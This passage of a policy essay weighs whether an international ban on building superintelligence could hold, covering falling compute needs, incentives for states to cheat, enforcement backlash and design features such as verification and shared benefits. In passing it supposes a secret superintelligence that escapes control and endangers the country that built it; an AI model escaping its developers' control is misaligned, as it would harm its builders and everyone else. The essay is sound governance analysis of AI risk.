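Concealment would also become easier as training came to need less computation. A training run that occupies 20,000 H100s for six weeks takes 120,000 chip-weeks. If the computation needed for the same result fell threefold each year, the run would take about 500 chip-weeks after five years. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside inspected facilities, could then finish it in about seven months. But much of that reduction comes from research that a ban could restrict. If restrictions slowed it to a factor of 1.5 a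 year, the same run after five years would still take 16 chips about 19 years. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so these figures show only how much depends on the pace of research. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years and takes this as a reason to act quickly, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a ban could hold for decades.

The size of the prize makes cheating more tempting. In the worked example, a state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90% if it races while its rival pauses, and a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting supremacy might accept considerable risk for that advantage. But a secret superintelligence that escaped control would also endanger the country that built it, whereas the makers of a biological weapon can at least hope to vaccinate their own soldiers. A leader who believed in this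 danger would have little reason to cheat, so cheating would most likely come from leaders who doubted it.

Secrecy can make a programme more dangerous, but a hidden team that believed everyone else had stopped would be under less pressure to cut corners than companies are in today's open race. It would lose that advantage if it suspected that others were cheating too.

Frontier companies are already trying nearly as hard as they can, so a ban could do little to increase their effort, but governments could do much more. The US and China have mostly left frontier development to companies, and either government could respond to a ban it didn't trust by starting a secret national project with a military budget. This seems the most plausible way for a ban to provoke pursuit. Such a project might also take over the staff and data centres of companies that the ban had closed, in which case some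 of its effort would replace theirs rather than add to it.

Enforcing a ban could also provoke pursuit. Miotti suggests that countries in the agreement could use export controls and sanctions against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence. This is feasible because Western countries and their partners control the chip supply chain. But the same kind of pressure encouraged Chinese suppliers to replace American technology. President Trump made this point in November, saying that if the US won't sell chips, "they'll make them themselves". A ban that relied on denying chips to outsiders might work well for several years while encouraging them to build factories that would eventually make the ban ineffective. China's participation therefore matters more than that of any other country outside the chip supply chain.

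The secret-builder objection is weak for the next few years if the US and China both join and accept inspections. It is much stronger if either stays out, or if computing requirements keep falling at their present rate. Secret development under a ban also has to be compared with what reckless developers could do without one: work openly, buy as many chips as they could afford, and build on everyone else's research.

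### What could make a ban provoke less

Legislators and diplomats could design a ban to reduce the pressures that make others pursue a forbidden technology:

- Equal obligations would answer the main Chinese complaint, that Americans want China to slow down while they stay ahead. American and Chinese developers would have to stop at the same capability limit on the same day. Equality can't prevent cheating, since the Soviet Union broke a treaty that bound everyone equally.
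- Verification would give each state evidence that its rival had stopped, and would also make cheating less rewarding. Suppose inspectors usually discovered a secret project early enough for the other state to catch up, so that a cheat won only 60% of the time instead of 90%. In the worked example, pausing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, as long as C exceeded about 0.4.
- Certainty would discourage people from holding out for repeal, since they seem to resist a restriction more when they think they might escape it. Clear limits and penalties would help, as would support from both main American parties, because a ban that depended on one president would look temporary from the start.
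- A short interval between announcement and effect would leave developers little time to rush. Governments could freeze the largest training runs while they negotiated the rest, although they would first have to agree on the freeze.
- Permitted uses would reduce the number of people with a reason to defy the ban. Hospitals and businesses that could keep using today's AI, and buying chips to run it, would have little need for a rival supply.
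- Shared benefits would make losing the race less frightening. If the loser in the worked example still got half the value of a safe win, the thresholds for pausing would fall from about 2 and 22 to 0.5 and 10. A state that put C at 5 would need only 12% confidence in its rival instead of 38%. Governments could start by sharing medicines and other products of permitted AI, and promise shared access to any superintelligence that they later judged safe.

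Verification and shared benefits have the largest effects in the example because they change what a state can gain by cheating. They are also the hardest to arrange. Inspectors would need access to sites that both governments treat as secret, and a promise to share superintelligence would be hard to enforce against whoever had it. Equal obligations are easier to write down, but an American president who accepted them would have to give up a lead that officials of both parties have spent years protecting.

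### A certain ban that can still end

People can't be certain a ban will last if legislators intend to lift it. The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a ban that would not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Companies would have a reason to spend money persuading scientists and voters that it was time to lift the ban, and researchers who hoped that time was near might find the restriction harder to accept.

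A temporary ban also gives states a reason to prepare for its end, because the state with the most chips and trained staff then would have a head start. Each government might therefore legally build up both, and each would see the others' buildup as a sign of cheating. A permanent ban would give states less reason to prepare, but it would also give up any benefits superintelligence could safely offer.

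Drafters could make the terms of a temporary ban more certain without fixing its end date. They could set a minimum period, perhaps ten years, during which nobody could lift the ban, and publish in advance the tests that a safety method would have to pass. But states might begin preparing as the minimum period ran out. Scientists observed the recombinant DNA halt of 1974 even though it was openly temporary, but it lasted only months, and nobody expected that the first laboratory to resume work would dominate the rest.

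Requiring a joint decision to lift the ban would help more, especially if the participants had also agreed to share the resulting system. No state could then gain much by being ready first. MIRI's draft partly does this by giving the US and China each a veto over the coalition's decisions. If the veto covered lifting the ban, neither could end it alone, but either could keep it in place long after the other was satisfied that the danger had passed.
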